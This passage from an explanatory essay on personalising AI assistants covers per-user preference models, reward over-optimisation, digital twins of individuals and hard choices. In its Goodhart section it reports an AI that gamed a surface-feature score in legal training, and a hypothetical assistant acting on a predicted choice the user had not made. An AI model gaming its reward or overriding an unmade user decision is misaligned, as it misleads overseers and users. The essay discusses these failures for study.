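Cai and colleagues also learn the starting weights for new users. During training, they adapt the weights to a few of one user's comparisons, test the adapted weights on that user's other comparisons, and adjust the starting weights and shared components so that the next adaptation works better. They give more influence to users who are hard to predict, because otherwise the starting weights would mainly suit the majority.

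The choice of questions matters too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that uses active learning to choose the comparisons expected to be most informative. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a test with 960 people in which a method that asks a few questions beat a baseline that asked the same number. The test was partly artificial because each participant first received an instruction about personalisation.

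An assistant that learns on the job can do harm before it has learned enough. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, found that simulated agents took fewer harmful actions while learning if they judged which actions are similar much as people do. If Maria scolds an assistant that judges similarity this way for opening a private letter, it should also become less willing to read her messages.

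The model can also work from a written description of the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write a persona from a user's past choices, then adds it to the prompt. Maria could read such a persona and correct it. The personas significantly improved the predictions of language models acting as judges, but helped trained preference models only slightly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot replies, only 4,169 of 23,025 training entries came with a persona, because the other users had supplied too little data to write one.

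In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask users for the profile directly. Each person rates the importance of six values, including curiosity, security and fairness, from 0 to 1. A network estimates how far an action supports or violates each value, and the system ranks actions by combining these estimates with the person's ratings. In a study of 40 people and 11 household scenarios, its rankings matched participants' choices better than the rankings of several language models, including GPT-5. But the ratings are self-reported, so someone who misjudges their own priorities would get a ranking that reflects that mistake.

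The simplest method is to paste the user's past comparisons into the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether models learn the user's preferences this way by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels and rerunning the predictions. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86% stayed the same, even though the new labels described someone with the opposite tastes. The models did use the comparisons, which raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one case, but they may have relied on other clues, such as the topics a user asked about. Wang and colleagues instead use each comparison to adjust a small set of the model's parameters for that user. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the predictions.

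### How much individual models gain

The table below shows how often a model scored the reply a user chose above the one they rejected, on comparisons held back from training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Xu and colleagues' figures are for users new to the model, and Wang and colleagues' are for the smaller of their two base models. In each row, the individual model is the one its developers propose.

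| Dataset | Users | Pooled model | Individual model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 78.1% | 81.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR (summaries) | Real | 64.3% | 70.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 63.2% | 71.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 89.0% | 95.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% | Wang and colleagues |
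| UF-P-4 | Simulated | 58.4% | 64.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| UF-P-2 | Simulated | 49.9% | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |

The gains for real users are about 3 and 6 percentage points. The largest gain, 25 points, is for simulated users, and the designers decide how much those users disagree. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. The pooled model gets 89% on PersonalLLM in one paper and 49% in the other.

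Each new Chatbot Arena user supplied 12 comparisons, which is few enough to be practical. But the 2.9-point gain there is about as large as the variation between training runs. Skywork V2, a ready-made general model, scored 67.4% on HelpSteer2, so more than half of the apparent gain there comes from the weakness of the pooled model in the table.

Xu and colleagues supplement a user's few comparisons with replies that nobody has rated. Their model first learns from the user's own choices. It then predicts which replies in a shared pool the user would like or dislike, labels those it predicts with high confidence, and trains again on these labels. To make scores comparable across prompts, training pushes the two scores in each comparison towards an average of zero. An early mistake about the user's preferences could become a label, and training on that label could reinforce the mistake.

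*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranking system that needs no comparisons. It used only people's past reviews on Amazon, Yelp and Google, and matched the strongest of the methods that learn from labelled comparisons. The test measured overlap with the wording of the review each person wrote, which may differ from what that person would most like to read.

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any of these models can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They gave the same answer both times on 68% of the comparisons, a measure called *test-retest agreement*. Agreement fell to 59% on comparisons where they had first felt only a slight preference. If each answer is an independent draw from fixed probabilities, 68% agreement means that even a perfect model would correctly predict at most about 80% of answers.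 The sixty users who prefer short replies with probability 0.8 would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These figures come from ten people and one task, so they don't set a limit for other datasets, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that one person rated the same chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

Outsiders cannot reliably judge replies on a user's behalf. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), preference models trained on people's ratings of personalised replies had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

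### Raters judge what they believe happened

A comparison can mislead the model even when a rater knows exactly what she wants. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it. The raters approved, so the system received a reward for the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the rater believed. If the developers know that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute her approval to grasping. In their theory, a sequence of events has features, and its true value is the sum, over features, of how much of each is present times how much the rater values it. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the amounts she believes are present.

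Suppose Maria reads a daily report on her father's care. Whenever it says "visit completed", she believes that he had both his meal and his tablets, and she rates the visit 10. Otherwise she believes he had neither. Her ratings show that the meal and the tablets are together worth 10 to her, but each could be worth 5, or the meal could be worth 9 and the tablets 1. If a carer cooks but forgets the tablets, the visit could therefore be worth either 5 or 9, and no number of further ratings would settle which.

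Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It disappears if the person's beliefs about what she sees vary enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce the features of every possible course of events. For Maria, it would be enough if some reports led her to believe that her father had eaten but missed his tablets. In general, the developers need to know her beliefs, or at least have a model flexible enough to represent them. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from a large pretrained AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea. Their proposal is also a partial person model, since it requires predicting what one rater would believe after seeing a given report.

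### Optimising against the score

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises hard for the measure. A preference model's score is such a measure. It combines what people want with some error, so choosing the highest-scoring output favours outputs whose scores are much too high.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that merit and error are independent across many drafts and follow bell curves of equal width. A draft that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and error accounts for the other 2. Picking it still helps, but half as much as the score suggests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes worse cases. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme merit, further optimisation first becomes useless and then lowers the true value. Optimisation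 remains useful if extreme merit is more common than extreme error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" preference model in place of people so that they would have a true score to compare with. They then trained a second model on the gold model's choices and optimised an AI against that second model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original AI, and then fell. During the rise, doubling the gain required about four times the divergence. The experiment measured how one preference model's scores can depart from another's, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

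Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train an AI directly on comparisons, with no separate preference model. Retraining the preference model on new human feedback slows the problem, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the last.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained an AI on legal reasoning using a score that measured surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scorings, the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the score averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The AI exaggerated the surface features so much that its answers hit the length limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines over-optimisation more strictly, requiring the true reward to fall as the score rises. By that definition, the legal model's training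 was wasted but was not over-optimisation, because the true reward never fell. A score based on surface features is also cruder than a learned preference model.

None of these experiments optimised an AI against a model of one person. A model fitted to a dozen of Maria's choices probably has larger errors for an optimiser to exploit than one fitted to the choices of thousands of people. If she happened to pick the friendlier draft several times, her assistant might write increasingly effusive letters to an agency she is about to sack.

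### Scores without reasons

Each of these preference models reduces a reply to a score, even when given a written profile of the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common scale. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all the considerations against each other. Choosing the length of a letter is probably such a task, but Maria's choice between a promise to her father and her own health may not be. She could pick one option today and the other tomorrow because she is torn. Someone who didn't care would also pick each about half the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula would give the two options nearly equal scores in both cases.

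Reasons also matter when circumstances change. Suppose Maria chooses short letters only because the agency's manager skims them. If a new manager arrives who answers every point, Maria will want to write longer letters, but the model trained on her earlier choices will still rank the short draft higher.

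## Building a language-model simulation of a named person, and how accurate it is

A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular real person. A twin of Maria can attempt any question put into words, including how she would react if her brother proposed selling their father's house. A preference model can rank drafts for her, but it can't answer that question. The twin's developers can test its accuracy by asking Maria the same questions and counting how often the answers match.

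### From a two-hour interview to a digital twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built language-model simulations of 1,052 American adults. They have since rewritten the paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the procedure described below is from that version.

1. Each participant talks to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer follows a script that sociologists wrote for an earlier project, with questions about the person's life story and views on current issues, and it makes up follow-up questions as it goes. The average transcript has 6,491 words.
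2. The participant fills in surveys, plays economic games for real money and takes part in five social science experiments.
3. The researchers paste the transcript, the survey answers or both into the model's prompt, tell the model to answer as this person, and add up to four questions. They first remove the person's own survey answers to those questions.
4. Two weeks later the participant repeats everything except the interview, which shows how often people agree with themselves.

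Other twins use survey answers instead of an interview. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. To simulate one person, researchers put all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the model's prompt.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers to change its parameters. Park and colleagues did this with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B.

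A twin can find an answer stated in the interview or infer it from what the person said. For example, one survey question asks whether the person has a supervisor at work. If a participant says she is enrolled in school, the model can infer that, as a full-time student, she probably has no job and so no supervisor. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. For the other half, the model has to rely on general information about people.

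If the interviewer had asked the same questions as the survey, the model could have looked up the answers, making the test too easy. The researchers therefore compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, and removed 27 survey questions that had a near-duplicate in the interview.

### How often the twin gives the person's own answer

The main test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and attitudes since 1972. The lowest score in the table below comes from a rule that uses no language model and predicts the participants' most common answer to each question. The last column shows how much of the gap between that rule's score and the participants' agreement with themselves each method closes.

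| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model given both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The gap is 79.5 − 59.3 = 20.2 points. The twin with both kinds of data closes 72.8 − 59.3 = 13.5 points of it, or about two thirds. Demographic facts add almost nothing. Unlike the prompted twins, the fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on answers to the test questions.

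The first version of the paper became known for a higher figure, 85%, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The twins, which then ran on the older model GPT-4o, gave the right answer 68.85% of the time, and participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The ratio gives credit for answers that can be guessed without knowing anything about the person. By the same calculation, always predicting the most common answer would score 75% (59.3/79.5).

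The twin may have closed less than two thirds of the gap, because a perfect model could match people's answers more often than people match their own. If each answer is an independent draw, someone who gives her most likely answer with probability *p* gives it both times with probability *p*². Agreement of 79.5% therefore allows a perfect model to score as high as √0.795, or 89%. Measured against that score, the twin has closed 45% of the gap.

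Most of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-pointed summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model mostly used what people said rather than how they said it. Maria's assistant might learn a good deal about her from half an hour of conversation.

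The twins also predicted personality scores better with richer data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the predictions of the twin with both kinds of data were off by an average of 0.47 per trait. Predicting the average score for everyone would be off by 0.65, and people's own later scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30.

Richer data didn't improve predictions in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and surveys were off by 0.29, twins with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was room for more accurate predictions. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same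 answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

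### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Columbia University, tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and found the results disappointing. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for 19 new studies, on topics including politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance. The studies had 1,784 participants, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions while simulating each of them.

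The team measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is high if people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

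| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twin misses by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for a model given no information about the person. The difference between the full twin and the demographic one is too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved more clearly, but at 0.20 it is still weak. It accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

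Correlations were higher than average for questions about reasoning, technology, conflict and personality. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good, apparently because the twins tended to give the more respectable answer.

Twins' answers can correlate better with people's real answers without being more accurate, as an example from the paper shows. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5. Each is still off by one point, but the twins now put the two people in the right order and the right distance apart, so the correlation for this pair is perfect.

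Something similar happened in the real data. For one question about lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins like these could help a charity decide whom to call first. They would be less useful to Maria's assistant, which needs to know whether she would pay for the earlier visit, whatever other people would do.

Some of the difficulty probably lies in the data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction method, XGBoost, separately on each outcome. It had the same information about each person, plus other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 people in its training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people,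 but only the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75. A few hundred examples are not many for a method with hundreds of inputs, so 0.29 isn't a hard limit. But the result suggests that 500 answers to standard questionnaires don't contain much information about how someone will respond to an unrelated question.

### Five ways the twins were wrong

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues later looked for them in their own twins, which used richer data and a newer model, and found that some were weaker or reversed.

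In 154 of the 164 outcomes, answers varied less from twin to twin than from person to person. The twins were also closer to the bare language model than to the people they stood for. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the model's answer with no personal data, and 0.252 away from the person's. Among Park and colleagues' twins, this depended on the data. Twins with only demographic facts matched the model's generic answer 75% of the time and the person's 61%. Twins with the interview and surveys matched the generic answer 64% of the time and the person's 73%.

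A narrow spread can be reasonable, because anyone making a single guess about an uncertain answer does well to stay near the average. But it means a twin will be furthest off where a person is most unusual, which may be where she most needs an assistant that knows her. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) avoids this problem by proposing that a copy should match the range of answers a person might give, with the right probability for each, since people don't always repeat themselves.

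**Stereotyping.** The Columbia twins' answers differed by only 0.132 from those of twins built on demographics alone. Even with 500 of a person's answers, the model still answered largely as it would for anyone of the same age, income and politics. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in twins built from a paragraph that people wrote about themselves. Twins built from the interview and surveys did slightly better, agreeing with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

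**Uneven accuracy across groups.** Twins in the Columbia studies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics or moderate religious attendance. With richer data, Park and colleagues cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. People in some groups also give less consistent answers than people in others, by 3.5 points for education, so one wouldn't expect the education gap to vanish.

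Some of a twin's opinions come from the model rather than the person. The Columbia twins were more likely than the real people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted. They were also more comfortable with hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising, and they rated ideas as less creative when the ideas came from humans. Park and colleagues found that their twins' answers had almost no liberal or conservative shift, which is reassuring about party politics but doesn't cover trust in strangers or in technology. An assistant that consulted a twin with these opinions might let a new carer into Maria's father's flat sooner than she would.

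The twins were too knowledgeable and too logical compared with the people they simulated. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to know it even when the people didn't. They also failed to show some well-known quirks of human choice, such as picking the middle option of three. Richer data didn't reduce these errors. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' twins stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money, and the interview and surveys made no difference.

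Their twins also reacted too strongly in the five experiments. When the twins were given only demographic facts, the typical effect of an experimental treatment was 8.2 times as large among them as among the people. With the interview and surveys, it was 4.9 times as large. The twins ranked the effects roughly correctly, so they could be used to predict which treatment would work best but not how well it would work.

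### Why the results look so different

Part of the contrast comes from what each team compared its twins with. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate in their first test, or about 88% of test-retest agreement, which looks similar to Park and colleagues' 85%. The Columbia team then scored twins of the same people in the same way and got 74.8%, so the twins had not become worse. The difference was that the team added a comparison with a model given no information about the person, which scored 73.4%.

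This can't be the whole explanation, since Park and colleagues' best prompted twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. Their questions were also easier to prepare a model for. Americans have been answering the General Social Survey for half a century, and language models' training data probably includes much about the results, whereas the Columbia team wrote many of its questions for its own study. The survey-based twins were also given the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and a person's view on one question about race helps a lot in predicting her view on the next.

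Their own studies show how much the language model's familiarity with an experiment matters. People tend to stay with whatever option they get by default. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, which the model's training data presumably described, but didn't show it in a new one.

Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report something similar for opinion polls. Their simulated voters came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. These are errors in population totals, not in predictions about individuals. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a reason to find fault with simulated ones.

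The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park and colleagues' paper took one person at a time and compared the twin's answers with that person's across questions. The Columbia team took one question at a time and compared the twins' answers with the real answers across people. The first method can produce a high correlation even if the model has no information about the individuals.

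Suppose Maria and her brother each rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. She answers 7, 4 and 2, and he answers 6, 5 and 1. A model that predicts 6, 4 and 1 for both of them has a correlation above 0.97 with each, because they both agree with the first statement and disagree with the last. But because it predicts the same answers for both, its predictions for each statement have no correlation with the answers across people.

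The personality scores in the current version of the paper may show the same thing. Twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error of 0.65 was no lower than the error from giving everyone the average score.

The teams also used different language models, but that seems to explain less. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and none did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. In Park and colleagues' work, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of interview-based twins from 68.85% to 69.4%, on a slightly different set of questions.

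Newer models are not necessarily better at simulating individuals. After initial training, developers train chatbots to be more reliably helpful and correct than most people are. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), researchers using the Psych-201 benchmark found that this later stage makes models match human behaviour less well, and that telling an ordinary chatbot to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions about individuals. The Columbia data are public, so anyone could test the latest models against the original participants' answers.

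If familiarity is the main reason, a twin should do best on questions similar to the data it has. A small study of anti-smoking messages is consistent with this. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ten ratings from each of 301 young smokers who wanted to quit. The researchers gave a model seven of each smoker's ratings and a profile of 23 facts about the smoker, and asked it to predict the other three ratings. The best twins got 45% to 49% exactly right on a five-point scale. Models that had not seen the smoker's own ratings reached at most 39%, even with the full profile.

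### Twins made from thinner or older data

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview to improve their assistant, so developers would prefer to use existing records, such as old surveys or social media posts.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used a European survey of people over fifty. They gave a model about 175 of each person's answers, including some to questions closely related to the one they were testing. Privacy rules kept the data off commercial servers, so they had to use a small model on their own machines. Any developer keeping a person model on the user's own device would face a similar limit.

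Across 15 questions, the extra answers brought the overall spread of responses about 29% closer to the real one than demographics did. The model was less successful at predicting individuals' answers. When it estimated people's chances of still working full-time after 63, the extra answers raised its correlation with their own estimates from 0.08 to 0.28. A conventional method trained on other people's answers to that question reached 0.44. The model also still pulled very high and very low answers towards the middle. On a question about what €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest, many real respondents answered incorrectly or didn't know. Twins with only demographic facts almost always gave the correct €2,420, and twins with more data also made too few mistakes.

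Simulations built from social media posts did worse. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, took 125 Facebook users whose personality scores were on record and gave four language models everything each user had posted, about 870 words on average. The models then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. They often did about as well without the posts as with them, and giving them more of a user's text didn't reliably help.

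Average error again made some of the results look better than they were. GPT-4's estimates of users' openness to experience were off by an average of only 0.50 points on a five-point scale. But most people in the sample scored high on openness, and the model tended to predict high scores for everyone. Its estimates were off by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

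In another test, the researchers gave the models the user's actual personality scores instead of the posts, and asked them to answer the questionnaire to match. Only GPT-4 managed this convincingly, and mainly for two of the five traits. So the other models, at least, couldn't consistently act on a correct description of the person, which means a lack of information wasn't their only problem. All four models are old, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better. Park and colleagues' results suggest that they do, at least when they have an interview to work from.

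### Whether a correct prediction means shared reasoning

These tests all check a twin's answers. A human simulation is supposed to reproduce the person's reasoning too, and matching the person's answers is weak evidence that it does. This problem came up most sharply with Centaur, a model of how people in general behave in experiments rather than a twin of one person.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of psychology experiments, which covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. It also did well on people and experiments not in its training data. Its developers called it a foundation model of human cognition and presented it as a step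 towards a single theory of how the mind works.

A model that correctly predicts people's choices in a new experiment must have learned real regularities in how people choose, because a model that had only memorised its training data would fail. The simplest explanation might be that it has learned something about the process that produces those regularities.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. He notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claim when they published the work in a journal in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign that the model works like the mind.

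The critics have the stronger argument, at least for digital twins. When the model correctly infers that a student has no supervisor, it isn't reproducing her reasoning, because she already knows whether she has one. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, predicting people's choices, however accurately, can't show which goals and reasoning lie behind them.

A better test is to change something that should matter to a person's reasoning and see whether the prediction changes as the person's answer does. The experiments on default options did this by accident. People tend to stick with a default whether or not the experiment has been published, but the twins showed this effect only in the published experiment. This suggests that they were drawing on written accounts of human behaviour rather than anything like the process behind it. HugAgent, which tested predictions of how a new condition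 would change someone's opinion, found a milder version of the same weakness.

Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model trained on human choices, and got worse results than with GPT-4.1. They suspect that Centaur's older Llama base model or the format of their questions may explain this. Training on human choices may still turn out to be a better starting point for twins than training a chatbot.

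## What accurate predictions of someone's answers leave out

Suppose Maria's assistant has a digital twin of her that always gives the answer she would give to the same question at the same moment. It is Tuesday evening, and the care home will hold the room for her father until noon tomorrow. The assistant can ask the twin any question.

### Answers that depend on the question

The assistant asks the twin whether to move Maria's father into a home, and the twin answers no. It then asks about the same move in different words, whether to take a room for him with a nurse on duty all night, and the twin answers yes. Both predictions are correct, because Maria would give the same two answers. But the assistant still doesn't know whether she wants the room, and if it asked Maria herself, her answer would depend on how it worded the question.

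Psychologists call this a framing effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it alongside research suggesting that people often construct a preference when they need one, instead of using a ranking they already have. In *Position* (2026), which calls for AI that reasons as its users do, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues note that some participants in studies of paired choices said they did not know at first how they wanted to decide.

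When people change their answers on a retest, that is weaker evidence against a fixed preference, since a fixed preference with random slips would produce the same result. Slips average out over many repetitions, but framing effects don't. If Maria would say yes to one wording 80% of the time and to another 20%, asking her a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of both figures without showing which one to use.

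One reply is that people's values stay stable even when their answers change. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, including tradition and self-direction. These are goals that guide people across situations and stay fairly constant through life. Maria may care steadily about both her father's safety and keeping her word, while the wording of a question determines which one she thinks about.

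Both sides could be right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate criteria, combines the results into a ranking where she can, and then acts. The criteria could be stable even if she combines the results anew each time. A model of Maria's values would then be more stable than a model of her answers, but it wouldn't contain a ready-made trade-off between safety and keeping promises.

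### Valuing things as one pictures them

When Maria promised never to move her father into a home, she was picturing the place where her grandmother died, with its shared bedrooms and locked doors. In the home near her flat, residents have their own front doors and furniture. The twin reproduces her mistaken picture of this home, so it predicts that she would refuse to put her father in "a home".

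Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values depend on things as they conceive of them, and that these conceptions may not match anything in the world. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

E_M[*u(X)* | *a*]

Here *M* is the person's own model of the world, *X* stands for the things she cares about, and *u* for how much she values each state of those things. She infers most of *X* instead of observing it. For example, Maria cares about whether her father is happy, which she has to infer from what she can see, such as his smile.

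An assistant that plans with Maria's model of the world inherits her errors. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious fall this winter at 5%, and the assistant, having read the nurse's records, puts it at 30%. If it used her figure, it would arrange too little help. It can easily use its own figure instead, because a fall is the same event in both models. But some of the things she values may have no counterpart in the assistant's model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which an accurate model of the world would not include. "A home" as Maria pictured it may be almost as hard to match to anything in the assistant's model.

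The assistant could aim at Maria's approval instead, but like the raters who watched the robot hand, she can only approve of what she believes has happened. She is happiest in weeks when she hears of no falls, and a perfect twin would correctly predict that she'd be pleased with a report that left out any falls that had happened.

Some concepts are less troublesome than that of a ghost. Wentworth thinks "tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien would notice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many value-laden words from the way people write. That should help with a word like "happy", but less with what Maria meant by "a home" two years ago. The assistant could describe the new place to the twin and ask again, but to decide which facts to include, it would need to know what she was trying to avoid. Asking Maria about the promise would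 probably help more.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Now suppose Maria knows all about the home and the falls, and has narrowed the options to taking the room or moving her father into her flat. The room would give him a nurse at night and let her sleep. In her flat he would have company, and she would keep her promise. She thinks neither option is better overall. One might conclude that they are equally good, but the philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, gives an argument against this:

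1. Neither the room nor the flat is better than the other.
2. The room with the first month free is better than the room at full price.
3. The room with the first month free is still not better than the flat.
4. If the room and the flat were equally good, anything better than the room would also be better than the flat. So they are not equally good.

Chang considers several explanations of what makes such choices hard, including ignorance. She points out that people can face the same difficulty when they know everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. She isn't missing any information, because she is the authority on how they taste to her.

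Another explanation for why a choice is hard is that no common unit measures both options. Chang replies that options without a common unit can still be easy to rank, since a lifetime's achievement plainly does more for someone's well-being than a slice of pie. A third explanation is that the options can't be compared at all, but Chang thinks this would leave no room for choosing rationally between them. She concludes that the options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

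Wang (2025) reports in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that most philosophers working on the subject think some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance, while a minority think ignorance is always the explanation. The minority view seems more plausible for Maria's decision about her father than for the choice between desserts. She is the authority on what tastes good to her, but not on whether her father would settle in her flat. Chang answers that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, just as they can be certain enough that they turned off the kitchen light.

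Wang explains why systems built to optimise a score can't represent such a choice. The closest they can get is to score the room and the flat equally, but then the free month puts the room ahead, and Maria doesn't see it that way. A common alternative is to list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The room and the flat would both be on that list, but so would pairs that are easy to choose between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

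Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several representations that allow for gaps in a ranking, including one that gives each option a range of values. Suppose the room gets 60 to 75, the flat 55 to 80, and a cheap home across town 20 to 30. Adding 2 points to the room for the free month gives 62 to 77, which still overlaps with the flat's range, so the model ranks neither above the other, but it ranks both above the home across town. A developer might also use a range to represent uncertainty about a preference Maria definitely has. The assistant needs to distinguish this uncertainty from a gap in her ranking, because further questions would resolve only the uncertainty.

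Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's proposal to build AI that recognises when options are on a par. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that models should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then resolve them by commitment. For Maria, a suitable output would state that the room and the flat are on a par and list the ways each is better. A language model can already label a choice as hard, but if the assistant makes the twin pick one option, the answer may look like an ordinary preference.

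Wang agrees with Chang that people can go from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning anything new. If so, Maria may have no preference between the room and the flat on Tuesday night, even if a perfect twin could predict that she will choose the flat in the morning. If the assistant refused the room because of that prediction, it would be acting on a decision she hadn't made. Someone who thinks hard choices always come from ignorance would object less, because they would think the prediction reveals what she preferred all along.

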